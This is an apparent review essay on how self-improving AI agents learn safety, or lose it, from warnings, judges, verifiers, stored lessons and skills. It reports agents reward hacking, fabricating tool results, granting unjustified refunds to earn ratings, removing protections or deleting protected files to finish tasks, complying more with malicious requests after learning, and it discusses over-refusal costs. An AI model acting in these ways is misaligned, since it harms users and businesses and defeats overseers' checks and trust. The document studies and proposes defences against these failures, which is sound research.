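In Gallego's control group, agents reflected on visible reward without the warnings. In Boat Race, the agent circles a track for twenty steps. Claude went clockwise by default, which earns 10 points of visible reward and 20 of hidden score. After one reflection on reward alone, its hidden score fell to 0, and after another it fell to −10. Gallego concludes that this kind of reflection makes agents less safe, because they use it to justify reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designer didn't intend).

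The results support a narrower conclusion. Claude's visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it was getting worse at both safety and reward rather than trading one for the other. The control group's prompt may have contributed to the decline. It stated after every attempt, even dangerous ones, that there had been no safety warnings, and then asked the model which attempts had triggered warnings. An agent with no information about safety might behave differently from one that keeps getting false reassurance.

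Missing warnings also can't explain the first drop, because Claude's first round was safe and would have triggered no warnings anyway. In a variant of EPO-Safe that gave the agent only a count of warnings for each attempt, Claude made the same mistake in the second round and scored −10. It then saw the warnings, and its score returned to 20. In this world, the warnings seem to have helped the agent recover from a bad revision, which the control group had no way to do.

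Reward alone was enough to teach the agent to avoid harm when the harm also lowered its reward. In Whisky & Gold, an item worth 5 points makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, so an agent that takes it usually fails to reach the goal. The control group learned to avoid the item after one round. Boat Race is the only one of the ten worlds and scenarios in which reflection on reward did clearly worse than no reflection.

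In Side Effects, where the harm was invisible, the control group learned nothing useful. Claude happened to take the detour once in the last round, but its own instructions were never to move away from the goal. The detour also scored 2 points less, and without a warning Claude had no reason to prefer it.

### How good the warnings have to be

The warnings in these experiments were close to ideal. The software calculated them from the hidden score, so they never missed a danger and arrived at the exact step that caused it. In the disk example, the agent would get a warning as soon as it sent the delete command, instead of a complaint from the user afterwards.

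Gallego tested imperfect warnings by adding false alarms to up to half of all harmless steps and noting in the prompt that warnings might be noisy. At the highest false-alarm rate, Claude's hidden score was 15% lower on average than with perfect warnings.

This average makes the method look more robust than it was, because an agent that learns nothing still scores well above zero in most of these worlds. In Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35 once a tenth of harmless steps set off false alarms. Gallego describes this as a partly safe policy, but an agent that traps the box every time also scores 35. In Absent Supervisor, the score fell from 41 to 17, which is also the score of the unsafe route, when a fifth of harmless steps set off false alarms. In both worlds, the agent had lost the entire benefit of learning. In Off Switch and Whisky & Gold, it lost nothing at any noise level, probably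 because the danger there is a single, distinctive square.

In Boat Race, the score fell to −10 when 5% of harmless steps set off false alarms, but recovered when false alarms were more frequent. Gallego suggests that frequent false alarms prompt the model to look for patterns. In one case, it wrote itself a rule to treat an action as dangerous only after warnings in at least two attempts, similar to how NLPG waits for several failures. The drop may also be due to chance, since Claude made the same mistake in other Boat Race runs.

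Missed warnings are probably a bigger problem than false alarms, as Gallego also suspects, but he didn't test them. Later attempts can show that an alarm was false, because the same step will often trigger no warning. But a dangerous action that triggers no warning looks like a success, and if it also earns more reward, the agent will recommend it when it reflects. Gallego also didn't test late warnings, which are the kind users mostly provide.

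Gallego argues that recognising damage is easier than explaining how to avoid it, in response to the objection that anyone who can build such a detector could simply write the safety rule. For example, a reviewer can see that the box is stuck without working out which side to push from. This is plausible, and it suggests that the most useful systems are those that recognise damage easily and accurately.

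### Letting a model judge the action

If there is no perfect detector, another model can judge whether an action is dangerous. In *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o generates risky requests, simulates the agent's tools and judges each action before the simulation carries it out. If GPT-4o rejects an action, a reflector model explains what was wrong and the agent proposes another one. The environment doesn't need a reset because the rejected action was never carried out.

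The judge knows what risk was planted in the scenario, but the reflector has to infer it from the request and the history. Zhou and colleagues report that safety rose above 80% after five rounds of reflection. They used the agent's own base model as the reflector to test whether agents could improve themselves. However, the preprint, *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), names GPT-4o as the reflector, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent itself.

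The procedure also raises the 80% figure, because the judge stops the process as soon as it approves an action. The early self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised similarly stopped once an answer matched the known solution. Some actions might have passed on a second try without any reflection. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the agents were fairly consistent across repeated tries. On 50 scenarios from ToolEmu, a safety test with simulated tools, Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 20% on the first try and in 12% on all five tries.

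Without the outside judge, reflection was much less reliable. When agents checked the safety of their own actions before taking them, Llama-3.1-8B's score on ToolEmu rose from 20% to 44%, but GPT-4o's fell from 34.7% to 26.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 38% to 28%. These are old models, but the results match the earlier findings on self-correction.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the agents' weights on the actions that the judge finally approved, rather than keeping the reflections as lasting instructions. The preprint calls this self-reflective training. Afterwards, four open models acted safely in 58% to 78% of the ToolEmu scenarios, compared with 20% to 36% before. The share of tasks they completed, which people checked, also rose by 20 to 52 percentage points, so the models weren't just refusing everything. Some of that increase may come from better use of the simulated tools, since the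 training examples also taught the models how a competent agent acts.

GPT-4o wrote the training scenarios and also judged most of the test results, so the agents may have learned GPT-4o's particular standard of safety. Zhou and colleagues rescored the command-line scenarios with a different model and with a fixed list of dangerous command patterns, and found the same trends.

### Checking what actually changed

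A judge that only reads the agent's log can miss damage the agent caused. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In one case, a user asked for new access permissions on the files in a folder and related parent folders, but the agent changed the permissions on every file in the home directory. The screenshots showed the command but not which files it had affected. The paper's verifier, also called SCOUT, ran its own commands on the machine and found that files holding stored passwords had become readable by other users.

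SCOUT works in two stages. A model first reads the task and the list of actions, without access to any tools, and names up to eight things that might be unsafe. It then inspects the machine and the old screenshots to settle each one. Separating the stages turned out to matter, because models reasoned far less when they could start using tools straight away. Chen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of unsafe runs that the verifier catches:

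F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With GPT-5.6 Terra as the verifier, F1 was 75.4 out of 100 with separate stages and 53.1 when a single prompt asked for both.

They then used the verdicts to correct the agent. When SCOUT judged a run unsafe, the software added SCOUT's explanation to the agent's system prompt as a safety constraint, reset the computer and let the agent start again, up to twice. A small model, Qwen3.6-35B, was both the agent and the verifier. The share of final runs that were unsafe fell from 30.2% to 17.2%, which is consistent with a drop from 35 to 20 out of 116 tasks. The benchmark's own evaluator did the final scoring, so the agent wasn't just learning to satisfy SCOUT. Feedback didn't consistently change the completion rate, which ranged from 43.1% to 50.0% across the different sources of feedback.

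This is good evidence that a model can help make its own behavior safer if it looks at the consequences of its actions. But the 17.2% figure covers only the last attempt, and without a reset, the unsafe first attempts would already have caused harm.

A preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to that situation. SCOUT checked each action before it ran and blocked those it classified as unsafe, with no reset. The unsafe share was 19.8%, or about 23 tasks, so blocking achieved most of the improvement. However, it can add up to 500 rounds of investigation to a hundred-step task, because each check can take up to five.

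### Learning from people's approvals

Many agents already ask users to approve risky actions, and each answer is a judgment about safety. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgments to revise rules that software enforces from outside the agent, so the agent can't overlook them.

Each rule combines simple tests that a program can run on an action. A rule might block any destructive command unless it affects a temporary file:

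block(e) = destructive(e) AND NOT temporary(e)

AutoSpec starts with rules that experts wrote. It replays past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe to find the rules' false alarms and missed dangers. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of tests that separates the two. AutoSpec uses that combination to build candidate edits, such as a new condition, an exception or a second rule, and keeps the best one if it improves the score on the labelled runs.

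In an example from Ma and colleagues, a rule that blocks all network calls also blocks harmless package installations. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a missed case in which a script sent stolen credentials out by another route, and adds a rule against actions that both read credentials and contact an outside server.

For agents that run code, the revised rules raised F1 from 0.698 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect, and cut false alarms from 31 to 2. For simulated household robots, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.933, and missed dangers fell from 35 to 3, while false alarms rose from 0 to 4. Ma and colleagues say they scored these rules on separate test runs, but the robot figures include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. The code figures imply 48 unsafe runs for the revised rules and 38 for the original rules, so the two sets of rules were apparently not scored on the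 same runs.

A separate experiment gives more reliable estimates. Rules learned from 70% of the runs scored 0.957 on the remaining code runs and 0.842 on the remaining robot runs. The code score may still be too high, because the safe code examples came from a model prompted to avoid setting off the safety tests.

Ma and colleagues tested the new rules by replaying finished runs, not by running an agent under them, so there were no retries or resets and they could not measure how many tasks an agent would complete. Fewer false alarms should mean fewer interruptions, but a blocked agent might give up or look for another way to do the same damage.

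The rules also depend on the tests that people have written, 16 to 24 in each domain. In the disk example, a test that recognises temporary files by name would have accepted "render_tmp", so the exception would have allowed the deletion. AutoSpec could correct this only if somebody had also written a test for open files.

### Learning without a second attempt

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 1,024 tasks, once each and in a fixed order. The agent could apply what it learned from a task only to later ones. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one on general safety and one on attackers who try to misuse the agent.

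The system revises the agent's written guidance and a guard, a small model that classifies individual actions as safe or unsafe. The agent's own model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stays the same. The guidance includes safety principles, lessons from earlier tasks, procedures for recurring risks, permissions for risky actions and a policy for what to do when the guard classifies an action as unsafe. After every task, the software updates the guidance using the trajectory and the benchmark's results for both safety and success. After 512 tasks, it trains the guard on the guard's earlier classifications. The training penalises the guard most for approving a dangerous action, and less for blocking a harmless one.

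| Setup, over 1,024 tasks | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Agent with a fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Fixed guidance and fixed guard | 28.4% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| SHE, an earlier method that revises safety guidance | 24.1% | 63.9% | 54.4% |
| Revised guidance, fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Revised guidance, retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

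Here, revising the guidance cut unsafe outcomes by about 10 percentage points and raised task completion by 31. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons the user's task, so better resistance to attacks can improve both safety and task completion.

The guard's training looks more useful than the table suggests, because it affected only the second half of the stream. If the first half was the same with and without training, then training lowered the unsafe share in the second half from about 17% to about 9%. The guidance had most of its effect early, since with a fixed guard the agent's results were nearly the same in both halves.

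The stream was also more repetitive than a real user's work. About 620 of the tasks came from only 31 groups, so the agent saw roughly twenty variations of each kind of task, and some of the rise in completion may come from that practice. The benchmark gave an official verdict after every task, which is much better feedback than most users provide. A company would need a reviewer, or a verifier like SCOUT, to judge the tasks instead.

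| Method | Who judges safety | Fresh start before a retry? | Ordinary task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Safe | Software that knows the hidden score | Yes, before every attempt | Goal still reached in Side Effects, at a cost of 2 points; no new tasks tested |
| SafeAgent | GPT-4o, which knows the planted risk | Not needed, since the judge acts first | Rose after fine-tuning |
| SCOUT | The agent's own model, with tools to inspect the computer | Yes, up to twice | No consistent change |
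| AutoSpec | People who label finished runs | No retry | Not measured |
| SafeCoEvo | The benchmark, after each task | No retry of the same task | Rose from 43.8% to 76.1% |

### What learning adds to a fixed rule

A designer could write a good safety instruction at the start instead of having the agent learn one. It is hard to tell from EPO-Safe whether learning works better, because none of its control groups had a safety instruction. The agent that didn't reflect was told only to reach the target efficiently. If its instructions had included "Don't make changes you can't undo", Claude might have walked around the box on the first attempt, without any warnings.

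Zhou and colleagues tested a fixed safety instruction in the system prompt. Across eight models, it raised the share of safe actions by an average of 4 percentage points on ToolEmu and 11 on their own scenarios. Having the agents check their own actions raised the share by 4 and 15 points, respectively. The averages are close, but the fixed instruction never made a model less safe, while self-checking did in 5 of 16 comparisons. So when an agent has no outside judge, a fixed instruction seems the safer choice.

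Both gains are small next to what an informed judge or fine-tuning achieved. In the SafeCoEvo experiments, too, adding fixed written guidance to a fixed guard made the agent no safer, although it helped the agent finish more tasks. The same kind of guidance reduced harm once the system could revise it after each verdict. General principles such as "protect private data" apparently don't give an agent enough information about the attacks and tools it will encounter.

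Under a stricter fixed rule, the agent would quit whenever it isn't sure that its next action is safe. This rule applies from the first attempt, so the agent doesn't need an accident to learn from, but it helps only when the agent has doubts. The agent in the disk example had none, and an agent in Side Effects has no reason for doubt, since nothing in its instructions suggests that the box matters.

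Quitting also leaves the work undone. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 tasks are dangerous, and the agent has doubts about 6 of those and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Under the quitting rule, it avoids 6 accidents, abandons 9 harmless tasks and still causes 4 accidents. It will cause 4 more in the next hundred such tasks, because the rule doesn't change.

A learned rule can prevent the repeats. It can also describe a safe way to do the job, so the agent doesn't have to stop. Claude's rule about approaching the box from the west did this. In the invented example, if the 4 unnoticed dangers all came from deleting folders that were in use, a rule about open files learned from the first accident would prevent the other 3.

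The two approaches therefore complement each other reasonably well. The quitting rule covers dangers that the agent can recognise but hasn't yet met, and learned rules cover those it failed to recognise. Learned rules could also reduce unnecessary quitting by recording which doubtful actions turned out to be harmless. The agent has to learn from its unneeded refusals as well as its accidents, since an agent that stores only the refusals can start refusing too often. Before taking effect, a new rule that permits something should also pass stricter tests than one that forbids something, at least where the action can't be undone. An agent that wrongly learns to ask before deleting a folder wastes a few seconds of the user's time, which is less serious than wrongly learning that the folder is safe to delete, since she may then lose her work again.

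## How lessons from ordinary tasks weaken safety

Agents learn mostly from ordinary work, such as fixing bugs, filling in forms and answering customers, and their lessons are about doing that work better. But in several experiments, agents that learned only from harmless tasks became more likely to carry out harmful requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution, where an agent's self-improvement goes in a direction nobody intended and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. The term also covers agents that retrain their own weights or build their own tools, but some of the paper's experiments changed only the agent's stored memory.

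### A coding agent that refused less

In one of these experiments, Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. They gave it the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, all of which ask for malicious code, before and after it went through 50 real software problems three times. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests when it had no memory, but only 54.4% with its own strategies in the prompt. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the other 25% of requests in the second test, the agent tried to help but its code didn't count as a success.

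The agent solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems with the strategies, up from 46% without them, although these may be the same problems it had practised on.

The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts differed in more than the strategies. The original prompt was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The later one also told it to use its memories of successful tasks to complete the current one, which might encourage compliance by itself. Setup matters to some extent, since another model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 46.3% of the same requests in one experiment and 36.3% in another before it had learned anything. But a 10-point difference wouldn't explain a 45-point drop. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate also fell, from 46.3% to 11.9%, after it stored experience from writing short Python functions.

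### The same effect in seven models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect much more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They first used Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable workflows. Web agents learned from 812 harmless tasks on simulated shops, forums and other sites, and household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents harmful requests. At each step, the agent read the three stored items that seemed most relevant. GPT-4o judged the results.

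The table shows attack success rates before and after learning. BrowserART has 100 harmful requests for browser agents, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household instructions.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
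| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, including Claude's six extra successes out of 100, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in all 21. Claude initially complied with the browser requests least often, but its rate still rose by about a third, as GPT-4o's did. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

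Zhao and colleagues then repeated the tests with ReasoningBank, whose memory keeps growing as the agent works. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Hundreds of further tasks therefore didn't make the agent much less safe.

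### Longer prompts or the lessons themselves

Stored lessons make the prompt longer, and models often follow instructions less well in long prompts. To rule out prompt length as the cause of weaker safety, Zhao and colleagues measured how much text the lessons added, removed the lessons, and had GPT-4o lengthen the system instructions by the same amount without changing their meaning or safety requirements.

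| Average attack success rate, five models | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 41.2% | 23.3% |
| With lessons from ReasoningBank | 53.4% | 29.9% |
| Padding of the same length | 42.6% | 22.7% |

Length alone therefore explains almost none of the increase. But the padding was repetitive and general, and it lacked the heading that introduces the lessons as help with solving the task. A test using equally long lessons about an unrelated subject, under the same heading, would show whether the agent reacts to the advice or just to the suggestion that it has done similar tasks before.

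The number of lessons also affects safety. When GPT-4o read more entries at each step on the web tasks, its attack success rate was consistently higher, even though each entry was harmless by itself. Household agents running Qwen3-14B were less safe with seven or nine entries than with one or three. Like Ji and colleagues' work on distraction, these results are a reason to show an agent only the lessons it needs.

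### Why harmless lessons have this effect

Zhao and colleagues argue that safety weakens because the stored lessons describe how to proceed with a task and almost never when to stop. In one test, the agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved lessons about activating key components, locating and moving objects, and breaking a task into steps. The lessons were correct, but none mentioned fire. The agent explained why each one was relevant, then planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.

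Three annotators examined the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose one main cause for each:

- Sensitive execution means that the lesson contained an action that is fine in most settings but dangerous in this one, such as lighting something.
- Standard execution means that the lesson gave a generic procedure, such as opening one thing and then acting on another, and the agent applied it to a request it should have refused. One such request was to open a cabinet and break a window.
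- Format recovery means that the lessons mainly helped the agent produce a properly structured answer, so it could complete a task that it had previously bungled.

On BrowserART, sensitive and standard execution together accounted for at least 82% of the cases in every model. This supports the explanation, but the annotators had only these three labels, so they could not have recorded a different cause.

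Format recovery was more common in the household tests, accounting for 18% to 39% of cases. In those cases, the agents had been safe only because they lacked the ability to do harm. An attack success rate depends on both an agent's willingness and its ability to do harm, so any lesson that makes an agent more capable can raise the rate without changing its judgment. The harm is just as real, but a reminder to be careful wouldn't restore refusals, because these agents hadn't been refusing before the lesson.

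A small experiment by Shao and colleagues fits the same explanation. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool. Agents with a memory of about 1,300 past plans made up a result more often than agents without it, 70% against 60% for GPT-4.1 and 73% against 63% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The difference is only three tasks for each model. A memory full of plans would give an agent little guidance on admitting that it can't finish, which may explain the difference.

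### Habits that earned good ratings

An agent can also learn a bad habit because the feedback rewards it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent works in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. The agent's prompt contained three successful and three failed past interactions, the success rate of each available action, and a new request. In the service cases, an interaction counted as a success if the customer's satisfaction score was at least 90. When a customer asked only about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund because refunds had the highest success rate. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

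Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. In a run that people also checked, agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 14 of 40 cases with GPT-5, the lowest count among the seven models, and in 39 of 40 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. Without the memory, none of the models did this.

The control shows that the memory caused the behaviour, but not how often real memories would do so, because the researchers wrote the test memories so that the harmful action had the best record. The models also resisted more when the stakes were obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in all ten service cases but in none of the ten finance cases. In one finance case, it refused to advise a user on stealing from his grandmother's retirement account.

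In a second experiment, the agent built its own memory. One model played customers, another rated the replies, and the service agent stored each score and comment. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs show that it had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulated run, but it suggests that one high rating for a bad decision can be enough to make an agent's later behaviour worse.

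Requiring several examples before storing a lesson, as NLPG does, would guard against learning from a single refund that happened to earn a high rating. It wouldn't help if customers regularly gave high ratings for refunds they shouldn't have received, because the agent would soon have enough examples to store the lesson. The ratings are external feedback, but they measure only whether the customer is pleased, and the business also cares whether the refund was justified.

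### A reminder that lessons are only advice

As a remedy, Shao and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 workplace cases, the average share of harmful responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems, so the reminder apparently did not hurt its ordinary work.

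With the reminder, the agent's refusal rate also recovered only 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost. The reminder may account for only part of that gain, because the prompts also included warnings suited to the setting, such as an emphasis on safety when writing code.

Zhao and colleagues' household agents already had a similar instruction. Their prompt told them to use a lesson when they felt it was relevant, and to discuss whether to use each one before making a plan. The agent with the candle did this and decided that all three lessons applied. It was right that they were relevant to the task, but a lesson can be relevant without being a reason to do the task.

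### Reward hacking within one task

An agent can learn unsafe habits within a single task, even without a memory that lasts between tasks. Pan and colleagues (2024) described in-context reward hacking, in which an agent keeps improving its work in response to feedback and does more and more harm along the way. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a GPT-4 agent made its tweets more toxic as it revised them to get more engagement, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

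Wan and colleagues define the problem with two scores. For an instruction u and everything the agent has done up to step t, written τ_t, let R_h measure how helpful the agent has been and R_s how safe. In-context reward hacking has occurred when:

R_h(u, τ_t) > R_h(u, τ_1)  and  R_s(u, τ_t) < R_s(u, τ_1)

The definition covers agents that have become more helpful but less safe since their first step, so it excludes agents that were equally unsafe from the start.

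Error messages, which are usually good feedback, can make this worse. When Wan and colleagues allowed up to two simulated tool errors per run, GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 32% of runs, up from 10%. With up to three errors, the share fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. GPT-4 showed no such rise. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it, and sometimes the obstacle is a safeguard. In one illustration, an agent that can't delete a protected item tries to remove the protection.

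Their remedy, LCO, works as follows:

1. Before acting, the model reads the task and writes three to five specific safety constraints, such as not deleting protected files.
2. It generates several candidate actions or texts with those constraints in view.
3. The software scores the candidates. The model combines the best ones and rewrites the worst.
4. GPT-4o chooses the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. If they all break the constraints, the agent stops.

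With LCO, the share of GPT-4's runs on the tweet task in which toxicity increased fell from 76% to 37%. Random drift would produce an increase in about half of the runs, so toxicity no longer tended to rise. However, the drop is partly due to LCO's design, because it uses an automatic toxicity detector to pick tweets. A plain instruction to put safety before the task did slightly better than LCO with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, but much worse with GPT-4.

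On tasks with simulated tools, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22.2% of runs without LCO and 7.0% with it. The paper elsewhere gives 0.7% instead of 7.0%, so the improvement seems real but its size is uncertain. GPT-4's helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28 with LCO. In a test of different settings, the version with the best balance of safety and cost used nearly five times as many tokens as the plain agent.

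### Unsafe successes that become skills

When a task ends, any unsafe shortcut the agent took normally disappears from the prompt with the rest of the task's history. But if the agent saves the shortcut as a reusable procedure, it can do harm again much later. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill misevolution. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

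This harm occurs only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues built a benchmark that records each of these steps separately. It has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternate with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and take place in a new session that carries over only the saved skills.

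The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent programs and learning methods. The programs, which included Claude Code and OpenClaw, all ran the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 did harm there. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and made the agent carry out more malicious tasks in 17. Anyone who chose a learning method by its success on ordinary tasks would miss the increase in malicious ones.

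When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones as a control, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks alone, but they tested the agents with harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues looked for harm during harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that ordinary lessons make an agent more likely to do what a malicious user asks, but seldom cause it to harm a user who asks for something innocent. The unrequested refunds are an exception, and there the feedback itself favoured the harmful action.

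The malicious tasks also test implanted experience, in which an attacker tries to influence what an agent learns. The attacker here could write nine tasks but had no access to the stored skills. In the two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The 16.0% without any malicious tasks is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% in the control, so these percentages are rough. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update didn't weaken the effect. But the benchmark may overstate the general risk, because its designers searched for types of task that produced this failure and kept three that did so repeatedly.

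A defence called SafeEvolve acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it uses one. A critic model flags the unsafe passages in each new skill. A second model can then delete those passages or narrow overly general rules, but it can't add anything. When the agent looks for skills, the software ranks them by estimated usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent had retrieved gets a mark against it, and the software retires skills with too many marks. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks, and it suspends doubtful skills before retiring them.

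| OpenClaw, average of two learning methods | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed there |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging skills by usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retiring skills | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

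Each row is based on 150 runs. SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful runs from 32 to 6. SecureClaw did about as well, with 7, and its agents completed many more of the harmless tasks. Dropping skills that weren't useful also removed much of the harm, apparently because many unsafe skills didn't help with ordinary work. None of the defences made the agent much more likely to refuse malicious requests. It still carried out 66% of them under SafeEvolve, compared with 70% without a defence.

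### What stored refusals cost

When an agent's memory is full of ways to proceed with tasks, an obvious response is to add examples of refusing. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models, mixing 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones. From the harmful tasks, they had one group of agents store only the cases where it complied, another only its refusals, and a third both. They then measured how often attacks succeeded on other harmful tasks and how often the agents completed harmless ones.

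Storing only successful harmful runs made the agents steadily less safe. Storing refusals held the attack success rate down, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, agents that stored both fell between these two groups in both safety and usefulness. The pattern was the same across the models.

This experiment measures safety and adaptability in the same agents under the same memory system, so it shows a trade-off that separate tests could miss. The cause is less clear. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to over-refusal, which seems likely. But the agent reads only three stored items at a time, so a stored refusal can displace advice that might have helped, and the agent could do worse without refusing anything. Counting its refusals on harmless tasks would settle which explanation is right. If stored refusals are displacing useful advice,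 the software can keep them in a separate store, but if the agent is refusing too much, somebody has to change what they say.

How much the trade-off matters depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, u the drop in the attack success rate, and v the drop in the completion rate on harmless tasks. The number of harmless tasks lost for each harmful act prevented is:

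(1 − p)v / (pu)

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that stored refusals cut attack success by 25 percentage points and completion of ordinary tasks by 5 points (all invented figures). In 1,000 requests, the refusals would prevent 2.5 harmful acts and cause about 50 harmless tasks to fail, or 20 for each harmful act prevented. Losing 20 harmless tasks is worthwhile to save a company's only backups, but not to prevent a rude tweet.

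### Whether narrower lessons avoid the cost

Now suppose the agent refuses only under certain conditions, which a tenth of the harmless tasks meet. If it still refuses the same harmful requests, the number of harmless tasks it refuses for each harmful act it prevents drops to 2. If it refuses only half of those harmful requests, the number is 4. The rule about open files in the disk example is narrow in this way.

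Zhao and colleagues didn't vary how specific the stored refusals were, but other results suggest that narrow lessons reduce task completion much less. When Mao and colleagues removed the step in SafeEvolve that deletes or narrows unsafe passages, harmful runs rose from 6 to 11 and completed tasks rose from 61 to 67. Removing the step that retires whole skills instead raised harmful runs from 6 to 8 and completed tasks from 61 to 91. Editing skills thus prevented more harmful runs than retiring them and reduced task completion far less, although the counts of harmful runs are small.

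LCO's constraints are also narrow, since the model writes them for one task. When GPT-4 used only the constraints, without generating and combining candidates, it behaved unsafely in 2.1% of the runs with simulated tools and scored 7.42 for helpfulness, compared with 7.57 for the plain agent. SafeCoEvo's agents, which also had specific guidance, completed more tasks as they became safer, but they received an official verdict after every task.

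So narrow lessons can probably avoid most of the drawbacks of stored refusals, but they are less likely to fix the problem that made refusals attractive. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments became more likely to act on many kinds of harmful requests, and a rule about open files doesn't stop an agent from acting on a request for malware. Someone would have to foresee every danger to write a narrow rule for each.

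Keeping lessons out of the decision about whether to accept a task may work better. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused 99.4% of the malicious requests when it had no lessons in view, so the software could first show the model each new request without its memory, and load the lessons only if the model accepts. This should preserve most of the original refusals with only one extra call to the model. It wouldn't have prevented the leaked configuration files or the disk accident, because both requests were innocent and the danger appeared only once the agent was at work.

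## Checking a revision before it takes effect and undoing a bad one

A bad lesson does harm only once the agent acts on it, so the software around the agent has a chance to stop it first. The software can test each revision before the agent uses it (a validation gate) and roll back to an earlier version if a revision turns out badly. Both safeguards are harder to get right than they sound. In experiments reported in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents passed every test but later became unsafe because their environment changed. In some setups, they kept running after new tests had exposed the problem.

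### The permission cache

These experiments test program code, not written advice. A language model repeatedly edits the part of an agent that controls whether the agent may act, usually to make that part cheaper to run.

In the main example, the agent queries a permission service before every protected action. Each query uses 12 units, while looking up the version number of the agent's access token uses only one. The editing model detects that permission changes only when the version number changes, so it rewrites the program to store the last response and query again only when the number is different. The new program passes the full set of tests and uses fewer units.

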